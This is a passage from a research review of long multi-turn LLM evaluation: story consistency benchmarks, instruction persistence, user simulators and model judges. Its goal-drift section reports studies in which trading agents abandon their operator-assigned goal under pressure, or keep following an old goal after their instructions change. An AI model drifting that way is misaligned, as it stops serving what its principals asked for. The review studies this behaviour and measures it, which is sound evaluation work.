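Unlike a model working on a document, a model telling a story over many turns has to stay consistent with what it has added as well as what was there at the start. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with NCP-Bench, in which a model narrates an interactive story based on one of 100 films. In a typical failure, the model says that a door is locked and then lets a character walk through it.

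Each film comes with a list of facts that are true at the start, an ordered outline of the plot, and a set of commitments. A commitment may require something to stay true (the player remains undercover until exposed), events to happen in a certain order (the betrayal follows the alliance), or the player to achieve something. Gemini-2.5-Flash plays a character from the film and tries to disrupt the plot, for example by accusing someone before there is any evidence.

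The same model checks every reply, in separate calls, for conflicts with the established facts or the commitments and for failure to respond to what the player just did. If it finds neither problem, it adds any new facts to the list, so the narrator must stay consistent with more facts as the story goes on. A confirmed conflict ends the run. Otherwise the run continues until the narrator has met every goal or reached 100 turns.

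GPT-5.2 lasted longest of the six models, and 42% of its runs were still free of conflict at turn 20. If the risk of a conflict were the same at every turn, it would be about 4% per turn, and the average run would last about 23 turns. The actual average was 32.9 turns, so some runs must have lasted much longer than a constant risk implies. As with the documents, this could simply mean that some films are easier than others.

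The model that survived longest made the least progress through the plot.

| Model | Average turns | Share of plot reached | Commitments satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 9.9% | 11.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 10.6% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 13.2% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15.4% | 13.4% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 12.1% | 10.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 10.3% | 5.2% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 went through the plot about three times as fast as GPT-5.2, and Kimi-K2.5 got slightly further in under three turns than GPT-5.2 did in almost 33. Ma and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 tells the story at a more cautious pace. If contradictions arise mainly when something happens, a model that tells the story slowly will last many turns because each turn contains few chances for a contradiction. An assistant planning the Lisbon weekend could likewise avoid contradicting itself for a long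 time by asking questions and never choosing a hotel.

A model can therefore score well on turns by being cautious, but to score well on plot steps it has to advance the plot before its first mistake. Counting plot steps seems closer to what players want from a game that should reach its ending. But every model's average run ended near the beginning of the plot, and almost none of the 600 runs satisfied every goal.

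The difficult player explains part of this. In a comparison using GPT-4o-mini and a different auditor, a cooperative player raised the average run from 22.2 turns to 46.1. Commitment conflicts fell from 26% of runs to 9%, but conflicts with established facts fell only from 60% to 56%. Ma and colleagues conclude that the core difficulty remains whatever the player intends. This holds per run, but the cooperative runs were about twice as long, so factual conflicts were less than half as frequent per turn.

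With a memory system called HiAgent, GPT-4o-mini's runs lasted 30.1 turns and commitment conflicts fell to 4%. But the narrator ignored the player's action in 38% of runs, up from 13%. The researchers think this is probably because HiAgent's summaries lose the details of what the player did.

NCP-Bench ends each run at the first conflict, so it can't measure how well a model repairs one. A human game master who forgot about the locked door could explain that someone had left it open, and the players might hardly notice.

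### A standing instruction

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tests whether a model keeps following a single instruction, which is easier than keeping track of a growing list of facts. Each conversation starts with one rule, and the model is tested on it at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12. In one example, the user asks for every answer in exactly three bullet points and later asks for the pros and cons of several approaches, which invites a longer answer. The scripted messages in between stay on topic but never repeat the rule. A reply passes only if it follows the rule and answers the latest request.

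The average pass rate of seven models was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, and it stayed within two points in between. The decline came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which fell from 64% to 54%, while the average of the other six rose from 95.3% to 96.0%. This is good evidence against the idea that models in general get worse at following an instruction as a conversation grows, at least over a dozen turns.

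Two smaller tests ran to turn 50, with conflicting results. One used three models and 40 scenarios. Between turns 20 and 50, passes fell from 37 to 33 for GPT-5.4, from 19 to 13 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 40 to 38 for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. The other test left out Gemini and gave six models 12 scenarios each. They obeyed the rule in 68 of 72 cases at turn 12, 69 at turn 30 and 65 at turn 50, and GPT-5.4's result was the same at turns 12 and 50.

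Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring. The test with 40 scenarios required the model to follow the rule and answer the latest request well, whereas the test with 12 checked only the rule. A model could therefore lose points in the larger test without breaking the rule any more often. Neither test has enough scenarios to establish a decline of a few points.

When a model broke a rule in the main test, Zhu and Yuan copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to state its instructions, which it could do in 70 of 79 cases. This fits the earlier example of the cat and the lilies, in which a model remembered the relevant fact but didn't act on it. But in a smaller follow-up, Gemini stated the rule in none of ten conversations and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only one. In at least one case, Claude refused to state a rule it was following correctly. A model's apparent memory may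 therefore depend on how the tester asks.

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. GPT-5.4-mini has an overall score of 98.4%, but its scores for the five kinds of rule average 89.0%. Each depth should have 25 pass-or-fail conversations, which can't produce Gemini's 54% at turn 12. The average would probably still be nearly flat without such errors, but small differences between models or kinds of rule deserve little weight.

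Reminders helped the weakest model, Gemini, most. Repeating the active rule at every turn, checking each reply and retrying if it failed raised its pass rate at turn 12 from 54.0% to 78.4%. But an outdated reminder can lead models to follow the wrong rule. In another test, the user changed or withdrew the rule partway through. The models followed the old rule in 1 of 35 cases without reminders, in 26 with a reminder that still contained the old rule, and in none with an updated reminder.

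Goal reminders also reduced drift in *Drift No More?*, which used artificial rewriting tasks and τ-bench, a benchmark of conversations between users and tool-using agents. Drift levelled off in those experiments, whereas the documents in DELEGATE-52 were still deteriorating after 100 interactions. One plausible reason is that an instruction usually stays in the history, where the model can refer back to it at any turn, but the model in DELEGATE-52 never sees the undamaged document again.

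### A goal under pressure

An agent can obey every formatting rule and still start pursuing a goal other than the one its user wanted. To measure this, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage an imaginary investment fund, Apex Capital. The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the input, gave each agent a goal such as minimising the emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, representing three months, the agent received new prices and could trade stocks. The longest runs exceeded 100,000 tokens.

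The environment then put pressure on the agent to pursue the opposite goal. An agent meant to reduce emissions might read that competitors were making more money, or receive emails from pension funds complaining about returns. If it gave in, it received news articles praising its new direction. None of these messages contained an explicit instruction to change its goal.

The researchers scored drift by what the agent bought, so they didn't have to rely on its account of its motives. *φ*ₑ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal, and *φ*_b is the same share in a baseline run without pressure. The score for actions is *φ*_b − *φ*ₑ. If the agent invested 80% of its budget in stocks that fit its goal in the baseline and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2. A negative difference counts as zero, so random variation between runs can push the average slightly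 above zero even if the pressure has no effect.

Another score measures inaction in runs where the agent first pursues a temporary goal and should then return to its main one. The score is the share of the final portfolio still in unsuitable stocks, minus the baseline share. An agent that still has 30% of its money in such stocks, compared with 5% in the baseline, scores 0.25.

All four models drifted over 30 steps when they were under pressure and the prompt only stated the goal. Drift scores were 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make a profit. Arike and colleagues couldn't tell whether the profit goal was harder to keep because of the models' preferences or differences between the two sets of messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted more from the profit goal than the smaller models did. A prompt that told the agent to pursue only its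 assigned goal nearly eliminated the drift.

Agents found it harder to return to their original goal after a temporary one, even with the firmer prompt. They had to make a profit until the fund reached a certain size and then go back to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought in 240 runs, and it left only a few unsuitable stocks unsold after 64 steps of profit-seeking. GPT-4o-mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Agents were generally worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones.

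Newer agents drift much less on their own. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer model configurations in the same simulation. Under pressure to abandon the profit goal, these configurations showed essentially no drift over 30 steps, while GPT-4o-mini still drifted.

Menon and colleagues also changed the score so that an agent could recover. The original action score adds up investments over the whole period, so an early lapse continues to count after the agent has corrected it. The new one looks only at the current step:

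drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (suitable investments − unsuitable investments) / total budget.

An agent with all its money in suitable stocks scores 0, one with an even split scores 0.5, and one with everything in unsuitable stocks scores 1.

The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps and had a newer model take over for another ten. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure in their own runs, mostly continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before answering usually identified the correct goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

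All the models took over from the same GPT-4o-mini run, so a different history might have given different results. When the goal also changed after 32 steps of the run, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps of taking over.

This looks like imitation of the text in the history, but the newer model also inherited a portfolio. After the goal changed, many models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited, so part of the measured drift comes from earlier mistakes still in the portfolio. Prompt wording also mattered. GPT-5-mini recovered reliably only when the prompt stated explicitly that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

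Agents can also continue their past behavior after their instructions change. In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly switched too. The researchers did not announce the change, so an agent that kept pursuing profit may have missed the new goal or judged that its past actions were a better guide to what the user wanted.

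Inherited drift was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones despite pressure to treat the sickest first. Drift there was the share of patient pairs in the wrong order. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift. Sorting a queue offers fewer choices than trading, and an agent can correct a bad order in one step. The emergency room simulation also had only five repeated runs, compared with ten in the stock simulation.

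### When length itself was the cause

Drift in the stock simulation increased with the length of the temporary phase, but a longer phase also contains more examples of the agent pursuing the wrong goal. To separate the effect of length from the effect of those examples, Arike and colleagues replaced the phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was then much lower for every model, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku's score for inaction, and it rose only slightly as the message grew. Distance from the original instruction therefore explained little of these agents' drift.

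In a companion test, the researchers kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random text. Drift increased with the number of random replies, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is only suggestive. An agent that copies random text can't use the trading tools, so it gets a high drift score without pursuing any rival goal. A message that repeats one token may also be easier to ignore than up to 32 quarters of prices and trades.

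The length that mattered in DELEGATE-52 was the length of a single input. When Laban and colleagues removed the documents that the edits didn't need, the final scores of four GPT models rose by about 3 to 8 points. The task and the document to be edited were unchanged, so the extra text must have lowered the scores, either because of its length or because it was on a related topic.

Scores were also lower for larger documents. GPT-5.4 ended at 91.4 with documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 with documents of 10,000. The gap was 7 points after the first round trip and grew to more than 31. The researchers say that document size and the number of interactions compound each other. But the gap would widen even if every round trip did the same proportional damage as the first, since raising the two first-round scores to the tenth power gives a gap of about 41 points. Longer documents also contain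 more that can go wrong, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of having more work to do.

The evidence that more turns do harm by themselves is weaker. In NCP-Bench, the number of facts the narrator has to respect grows with the number of turns, so either or both could explain the falling survival curves. Zhu and Yuan gave models only one rule to follow as the conversation grew, and six of their seven models did about as well at turn 12 as at turn 3. Their tests at turn 50 come closest to measuring the effect of many more turns alone, but a difference of three passes in 72 is too small to settle the question.

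## Simulated users and model judges checked against people

In NCP-Bench, a language model played the difficult player and also decided when the narrator had contradicted itself. Most live tests of long conversations use models in these roles, because replayed messages can't react and hiring people is expensive. How well the scores apply to conversations with people depends on how closely the simulated user's behavior and the judge's verdicts match those of people.

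### Building a simulated user

A simulated user has to know something that the assistant doesn't. Otherwise the assistant could finish the task without a conversation. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, describe the simulator as a rule *π* for drawing the user's next message:

*q*ₜ ∼ *π*(· | *I*, *S*, *H*ₜ₋₁)

Here *I* is what the user knows and wants, *S* is the user's writing style, and *H*ₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far. For the woman planning the Lisbon weekend, *I* would include the eight guests, the wheelchair and the budget, and *S* might specify short messages with few pleasantries. The simulator also needs a rule for when to end the conversation, such as once the table meets every requirement or after 30 messages.

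The test also depends on when the simulator reveals each fact. If it mentions the wheelchair only once, in the second message, the test can show whether the assistant keeps to the constraint. If it mentions the wheelchair again before every restaurant recommendation, the assistant no longer has to remember it.

τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, is a widely used example. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer and receives written instructions, for instance to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle under certain conditions. The agent has a database, tools for changing it and a set of company policies. A run succeeds, as Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues explain in *Lost in Simulation* (2026), only if the final database exactly matches the expected one and the agent's messages contain all the required information.

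An agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, so τ-bench also reports *pass^k*, the chance that an agent solves a task in all of *k* independent runs, averaged over the tasks. Suppose an agent solves one task 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, for an average success rate of 70%. Its chance of solving the first task four times in a row is 0.9⁴, or 66%, and its chance for the second is 0.5⁴, or 6%. Its pass^4 is the average of the two, 36%.

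Pass^k measures reliability from one session to the next, so an agent could have a high pass^k on short tasks and still drift in a long session. The simulator's mistakes also lower the agent's score. If the simulated customer leaves out an item the agent needs to know about in one run out of ten, even a perfect agent has a pass^4 of only 66%.

### Do the results carry over to people?

*SimulatorArena* gives the most favourable evidence. Dou and colleagues paid 107 people to use nine models for maths tutoring or document writing, which produced 909 conversations averaging about seven turns. GPT-4o then played the users, and a model rated the assistants on the same ten-point scale the people had used. With a plain prompt, the rank correlation between the simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile of each user's knowledge, preferences and style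 raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70, at less than 3% of the cost of the human evaluation.

Those correlations compare 27 group averages (nine models at three levels of difficulty, or with three types of document), so they don't show that simulation can predict how a single conversation will go. In the document task, people rated all the models about equally except for two weak ones, Phi-3 small and medium. If the six groups for those two models came last in both rankings and the simulator ordered the other 21 at random, the expected correlation would be about 0.52. The 0.70 correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the simulator can rank good assistants.

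The profiles may also have given the simulator unrealistic help, because GPT-4o extracted them from the real conversations. A user who kept asking a poor tutor to repeat things could get a profile that describes them as often asking for repetition. That profile would then give the simulator some information about how well the original tutor did.

Seshadri and colleagues found that an agent's success rate depends on which model plays the user. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks in τ-bench and changed only the model simulating the customer.

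| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The lowest and highest rates differ by nearly nine points, enough to rank one agent above another in many published comparisons. The exact gap is uncertain because each rate is the average of three runs, and the standard deviation across runs was more than three points for both the lowest and the highest. Sonnet 4.5 may also have seen τ-bench tasks during training.

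The same researchers then had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had run each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and they chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. This selection made the average simulated success rate 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, which is close to that average, but the gaps were larger when tasks were grouped by difficulty. Tasks that always failed in simulation succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and tasks that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

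Some of that mismatch would probably have appeared even if the same simulator had been run again. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks were probably in the lowest group by chance. A fresh set of simulated runs would have given a fairer comparison.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison, in which 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one. It was below 63.6% with four models trained to imitate people, which the researchers attribute to those models' difficulty following the task instructions.

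The people in this study were also acting from a script. A participant who overlooked a detail in the instructions could make a run fail, whereas a real customer would normally know which flight they wanted. Some of the gap between 63.6% and 77.8% may therefore come from participants' mistakes rather than from simulators being too easy.

The results also depend on which people take part. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap was nearly 19 points. A simulator can match both groups only if it simulates them separately.

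### Help that a real user wouldn't give

Simulated customers tend to disclose more at the start than people do. In an example from Zhou, Sun and colleagues, the simulator opens with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a real customer asks for help with a return and gives only a first name. This can make a coherence test much easier. In the sharded experiments, models scored far higher when they received all the information in one message, and a simulator that discloses everything early creates nearly the same condition.

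Simulators also push back less. The human participants complained more and used more accusing language. GPT-4o, playing the customer, changed its approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people, usually by politely offering other information. Only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of the human ones. These counts come from word lists and text patterns applied to every message, so they don't show how a user responds to a particular error.

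A simulated user that reveals information early makes a test easier, but one that pushes back weakly can make it harder, because the agent gets fewer clear signals that it has made a mistake. The simulated user in the sharded experiments was passive in this way and may have made models look worse than they would with attentive people. Simulators therefore may not always make agents look better than they would with people, although most did on τ-bench.

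A simulated user's messages can also be more technical than a real user's. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, describe a real user who wanted an on-screen overlay for a video game and complained that its colours weren't updating. The simulated version of this user told the agent that "Profile.is_animated is a property" and specified which function calls to fix. A simulator built on the same model, GPT-5.6 Terra, included code in its messages about 3.5 times as often as real users did.

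This kind of help raises the session's repair rate without improving the agent. If the simulated woman in the Lisbon example told the assistant to check its table for venues without lifts, the assistant would probably remove the rooftop bar. The real woman might have noticed the problem only when she arrived.

Simulators can drift as well, since they are language models in the same long conversation. In another example from Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, a user repeatedly asked for a payment card image in 8K resolution, and the simulator's profile included this requirement. The simulated user dropped the requirement during the conversation and approved a 1920 × 1080 pixel image. If a tester measures success by the simulated user's approval, an agent that forgot the requirement gets the same score as one that met it.

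### Faults that the usual checks miss

Developers often check whether a simulator's messages resemble human ones and stay consistent with its profile. To find out what such checks can detect, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues introduced ten faults into simulators. They took real sessions in which people worked with agents on things such as apps and games, and replayed each session with a normal simulator and again with a faulty one. Both replays used the same agent, opening message and files. The faults included pursuing a different goal, dropping constraints, accepting broken work, stopping too soon and disclosing everything at the start.

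The researchers then applied the evaluation methods from *SimulatorArena*, *SWE-Together* and VISTA, a toolkit for simulating users. They counted a fault as detected if at least one of a method's measures gave the faulty replays reliably lower scores. The *SimulatorArena* and *SWE-Together* methods each detected six of the ten faults, and VISTA's detected five.

All three failed to detect a simulator that favoured one agent by excusing its errors, accepting imperfect work and giving it warmer feedback. A friendly message can sound human and fit the profile, so the bias may be visible only when comparing how the simulated user treats different agents. Missing this bias is among the most serious failures for a benchmark meant to rank agents.

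Some measures rated faulty simulators above normal ones. When the simulated users accepted broken work, VISTA's best measure scored normal replays above the faulty ones in only about 1% of comparisons. Some other measures rated simulated users who stopped too early as more human than normal ones, because the normal simulator wrote more messages than real users did.

Even a normal simulator can fail to distinguish between agents. In one pair of replays, a user wanted a name, logo, banner and description for a video channel. One agent produced the logo and banner as image files, while the other supplied only prompts for making them with another program. The simulated user called both agents' work "perfect".

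The researchers propose their own set of measures, one of which compares the simulator's ranking of agents with a ranking based on real users' reactions. Together, the measures detected all ten faults, but the researchers had devised the faults as well as the measures. The favouritism lowered agreement with the reference ranking by only 0.04. When just a tenth of the replays in the test were faulty, the ranking measure separated biased from normal sets hardly better than chance.

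### What simulation can support

A simulator that resembles people more closely doesn't necessarily rank agents better. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. One based on Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to real users' overall patterns of behaviour, but the less lifelike *SimulatorArena* simulator produced the ranking of nine agents that agreed best with the reference ranking, with a Kendall correlation of 0.67. If there were no ties, it put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as the reference, compared with 26 for the Sonnet 5 simulator. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the reactions behind both the simulated and reference rankings, so a bias in that model could raise the agreement.

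Simulation therefore seems useful for comparing agents under identical conditions, especially when the difference is large and appears with several simulators. It also suits controlled tests, such as whether goal reminders reduce drift. The evidence is much weaker for absolute success rates, gaps of a few points between agents, or how often real users would rescue a session.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend testing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. Instructing a simulator to behave more like a person may not be enough. When the team rewrote the prompt for a GPT-5-mini simulator based on their findings, some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

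A check of simulated users against people should include long sessions if the claim is about long sessions. Seven turns of maths tutoring are weak evidence that a simulator can stay impatient, forgetful or firm about an 8K image for a hundred turns.

### Human labels for single turns

The other part of a simulated test is the scoring. Subasic and colleagues collected some of the most detailed human labels for conversation in the UPHELD dataset. Annotators saw a conversation up to some point, the next message, written by a professional writer, and an alternative from a language model or a control. Five people judged how closely each of 30,715 alternatives matched the original in content and style, and whether it was a reasonable continuation.

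The annotators agreed only moderately, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.33. A kappa of 0 means people agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree. All five annotators gave the same answer for about a quarter of the items. They agreed more about the two kinds of control, random messages and rephrased versions of the original, so they could clearly recognise extreme cases.

Model judges matched human answers more often when people agreed with each other. A judge that answered yes or no matched the most common human answer 93% of the time when all five annotators agreed, 80% when three or four did, and about 76% when only two did. If testers report only a judge's average accuracy, that figure may therefore mainly reflect how many easy cases they included.

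On content, the judges' scores correlated with the human labels at 0.23 to 0.40, while a simple measure of similarity in meaning reached 0.58. That comparison may be unfair to the judges, because the human annotators and the similarity measure both used the original message for comparison, while the paper describes its judges as working without a reference. A combination of several measures reached 0.63 on UPHELD but only 0.23 on a second dataset and 0.32 on a third, so it was partly fitted to UPHELD.

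The labels provide little evidence about long-run coherence. The annotators read an average of 560 characters of history, roughly a hundred words. Reasonableness scores were also similar across models. Most models can write a sensible next message, and annotators who see so little history have few earlier statements to check it against.

### Why an average can hide a contradiction

A contradiction involves at least two turns, and each may be good on its own. Suppose the Lisbon assistant schedules the museum for Saturday morning at turn 3, then says at turn 60 that the museum is closed on Saturdays and suggests a tram ride instead. A judge shown only one exchange at a time could reasonably give both replies nine out of ten, since each is clear and helpful.

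Even if the judge notices a contradiction, averaging the scores across turns nearly hides it. If 99 turns score 9 and the contradictory one scores 0, the average is 8.91. An assistant with no contradictions but slightly less polished replies could score 8.8 and rank lower. A better report would give the number of contradictions and the turn where each occurred, separately from the average quality.

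A judge that looks for contradictions by comparing every pair of turns has to check 45 pairs in a ten-turn conversation and 4,950 in a hundred-turn one. Comparing each new reply with a list of established facts takes less work, but the judge can then miss contradictions if the list is incomplete. For example, if the list omits that a museum visit was planned for Saturday, the judge will miss a reply at turn 60 that contradicts that plan.

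### Ratings of whole sessions

People can also rate a complete session, which takes its overall usefulness into account, but these ratings vary a great deal. Dou and colleagues compared pairs of people who had used the same assistant for the same type of task and topic. The two people's ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point out of ten in 41.9% of pairs for documents and 55.9% for maths problems. This variation partly reflects real differences in how the assistant performed, because each person had a different conversation. In 35.3% of the maths pairs, one person reached the right answer and the other didn't.

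Model judges tend to give higher ratings than participants do for how a session felt. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate sessions that people had already rated. It scored the agent higher than people did on how human it seemed and whether the user would use it again, but slightly lower on whether it completed the task. Overall, it overestimated quality by 18% of the rating scale. Part of the gap may be because a judge reading a transcript doesn't have to wait for an answer or type an address twice.

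A fixed rule avoids this leniency but can measure something different from what users care about. Of the runs that τ-bench's automatic check marked as failures, the participants considered 70.6% successful. Of the runs it marked as successes, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. These disagreements alone don't show which verdict was correct. The check accepts only one final database state, so it can reject a valid alternative, while customers can't see the database, so they can wrongly believe that an agent cancelled the right order.

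Neither kind of score shows which turns went wrong or how often the customer had to correct the agent.

### Rubrics and parsers

A rubric breaks a broad judgement into smaller questions, such as whether every place in the final plan has step-free access. BEAM and Hy-MultiTurn, two of the benchmarks with long supplied histories, score responses this way. The smaller questions are easier to answer consistently, and the answers show what failed. But a rubric written in advance covers only the problems its author expected. A list of the woman's requirements would catch the rooftop bar but not the assistant's contradictory statements about when the museum is open.

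A program can check output that has a regular format. In DELEGATE-52, the benchmark of repeatedly edited documents, scoring programs parse each document into structured data and compare it with the original. Laban and colleagues tested these programs by removing parts of documents and checking that the scores fell in proportion.

They also tested whether general measures could replace the parsers, using 9,851 results spread evenly across fields and score levels. The best alternative was GPT-5.4 as a judge, which had a rank correlation of 0.634 with the parser-based score. Squaring this gives about 40% of the variance in the rankings. The paper's statement that general measures capture at most 25% of this variance applies to a harder subset of about 4,600 results, in which the edited document was within 20% of the original's length. There the judge's correlation was 0.474, or about 22% of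 the variance. Simple measures of overlapping text had correlations of about 0.40.

The harder subset is more relevant to subtle damage, such as a single wrong digit that can spoil a recipe, because any measure would detect an empty file. The comparison treats the parser-based score as the truth, so it shows only that the judge and the parsers often disagree. A sample of human verdicts would be needed to show how often each was right.

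Parsers also suit only a narrow range of material, such as recipes, accounts and code. No parser can check whether an explanation at turn 60 is consistent with a promise at turn 12, so testers have to rely on people or model judges for most open-ended conversation.

### An auditor with a list of facts

NCP-Bench makes the task easier for its auditor, the model that judges the replies, by giving it a running list of the story's facts. A second check must confirm any conflict the auditor reports. Ma and colleagues had experts review the final results of 100 runs with GPT-4o-mini as narrator. The experts disputed four results, all borderline cases where the auditor had reported a conflict with an established fact.

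This is good evidence that the auditor rarely raises false alarms, at least for one narrator, but weaker evidence that it catches every contradiction. About 95 of the 100 runs ended in a reported conflict, so reviewing final results mostly tests whether those reports were correct. If the auditor had missed an earlier conflict (say, at turn 6), the run would have continued and the result would have looked too good.

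The choice of auditor also affected the scores. With GPT-4o-mini as narrator, three different auditors found conflicts with established facts in 60%, 64% and 67% of runs. They differed more on broken commitments, at 26%, 32% and 41%. The average share of the plot that the narrator completed ranged from 7.7% with the strictest auditor to 16.6% with the most lenient, a wider range than the one across the six narrators in the main results.

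Ma and colleagues also report correlations above 0.96 between the auditors. Correlating the published rows across six measures, such as conflict rates and plot progress, gives almost the same values. The correlations therefore seem to be high mainly because every auditor found many factual conflicts and little plot progress. They don't show that the auditors would agree about a particular reply or rank narrators in the same order.

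### Judging longer transcripts

Accuracy on short conversations may not carry over to long ones. UPHELD, with a hundred words of history, and *SimulatorArena*, with seven turns, do not directly estimate how well people or models would judge a session of a hundred turns. Anthropic's warning that recall degrades as input grows also applies to a model judge that receives the whole transcript. A human reader may skim or forget what the assistant promised an hour earlier.

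If judges miss more contradictions as transcripts grow, a degradation curve will look flatter than it should. A judge may also make the opposite error, such as reporting a false violation at turn 80 because it missed the user withdrawing the constraint at turn 40.

Testers could measure both errors by taking transcripts that people have checked carefully and adding contradictions at distances of 5, 20 and 80 turns. They would also add harmless changes, such as a plan that the user has explicitly revised, and record how often human and model judges classify each case correctly at each distance. They could then use those rates to estimate how much of a curve's slope comes from the assistant and how much from the judge.

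## Sessions with little or no human guidance

Most of the tests described so far rely on input from a real or simulated user during the session. The user's request gives the evaluator a goal to compare the work with. Without a request, drift is hard even to define, because an agent that moves from booking hotels to writing a history of Lisbon's trams hasn't departed from any instruction. The user's replies can also show where a mistake happened. The woman in the example marked where the plan went wrong when she wrote "stairs?". Without such a reply, an evaluator has to find the mistake in a log that may contain thousands of messages.

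An unguided agent also has to repair its own mistakes, with at most an error message or an unexpected bill to alert it, so its repair rate may be much lower than in a chat with an attentive user. With no user to decide when the work is done, the tester has to choose when to end the session. That choice can affect the result, since a conversation that looks sensible after seven turns may look very different after thirty.

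### Agents without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from four companies three times each in a loop of ten cycles. The prompt told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a private note, which the software passed to the next cycle along with the full history. The agent could also store notes in a small database and message a human operator, who replied briefly.

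Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs the agent gave itself a project and worked through it, in four it ran experiments on its own behaviour, and in seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 chose projects in all six of their runs, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy in all three of its runs, and Grok 4 produced each pattern once. Szeider set the randomness of every model low, so some similarity between runs of the same model is to be expected. (Grok 4's was set to zero, yet its three runs all differed.)

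One of the o3 runs is a good example of coherence without a task. The agent started with how ants find routes, proposed a "negative pheromone" to mark bad paths, and turned the idea into an algorithm. It then analysed a small mathematical model of the algorithm and wrote a simulation in Python. In the tenth cycle, it found four bugs by reasoning through the code, which it had no way to run. Each step built on the one before, so the transcript is evidence that the project stayed coherent for ten cycles, though it does not show whether the algorithm was any good.

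A run by Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to grade. The agent predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator about complex systems. Instead, it began by rereading its notes, called this a "fascinating result", and then predicted only the general type of its next action. Without a user's request to judge the run against, an evaluator could count this as abandoning a plan after one cycle or as a sensible response to a failed experiment.

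The agents also exchanged messages with a human operator, who prompted some of the repair in these runs, so they were less alone than the study's title suggests. Claude Sonnet 4 sent the operator an average of 8.3 messages per run, while o3 sent 0.7. In one Opus run, the operator challenged a connection the agent had drawn to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. The agent admitted to favoring "aesthetic rather than rigorous connections" and turned to more empirical topics.

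Szeider then had all six models rate all 18 histories for inner experience, not coherence. Each model treated each history as its own and rated itself from 1 (no experience) to 10 (full human-level sapience). GPT-5's ratings averaged 1.6 and Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 6.9. The same history could get a 1 from one model and a 9 from another, and the correlation between raters was only 0.23.

Judges would probably agree more about coherence than about inner experience, which is far more speculative to rate than whether an agent finished its project. But a session with no goal gives a judge little to check, so the score may depend heavily on which model does the judging.

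### Two models in conversation

When two models talk to each other, each reads mostly text written by the other, which may be a copy of itself. Ko and Geiping (2026) studied this in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, using 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics in which one agent had to support a statement and the other had to oppose it. In *self-play* both agents were copies of one model, and in *mixed play* they were different models from a set of seven.

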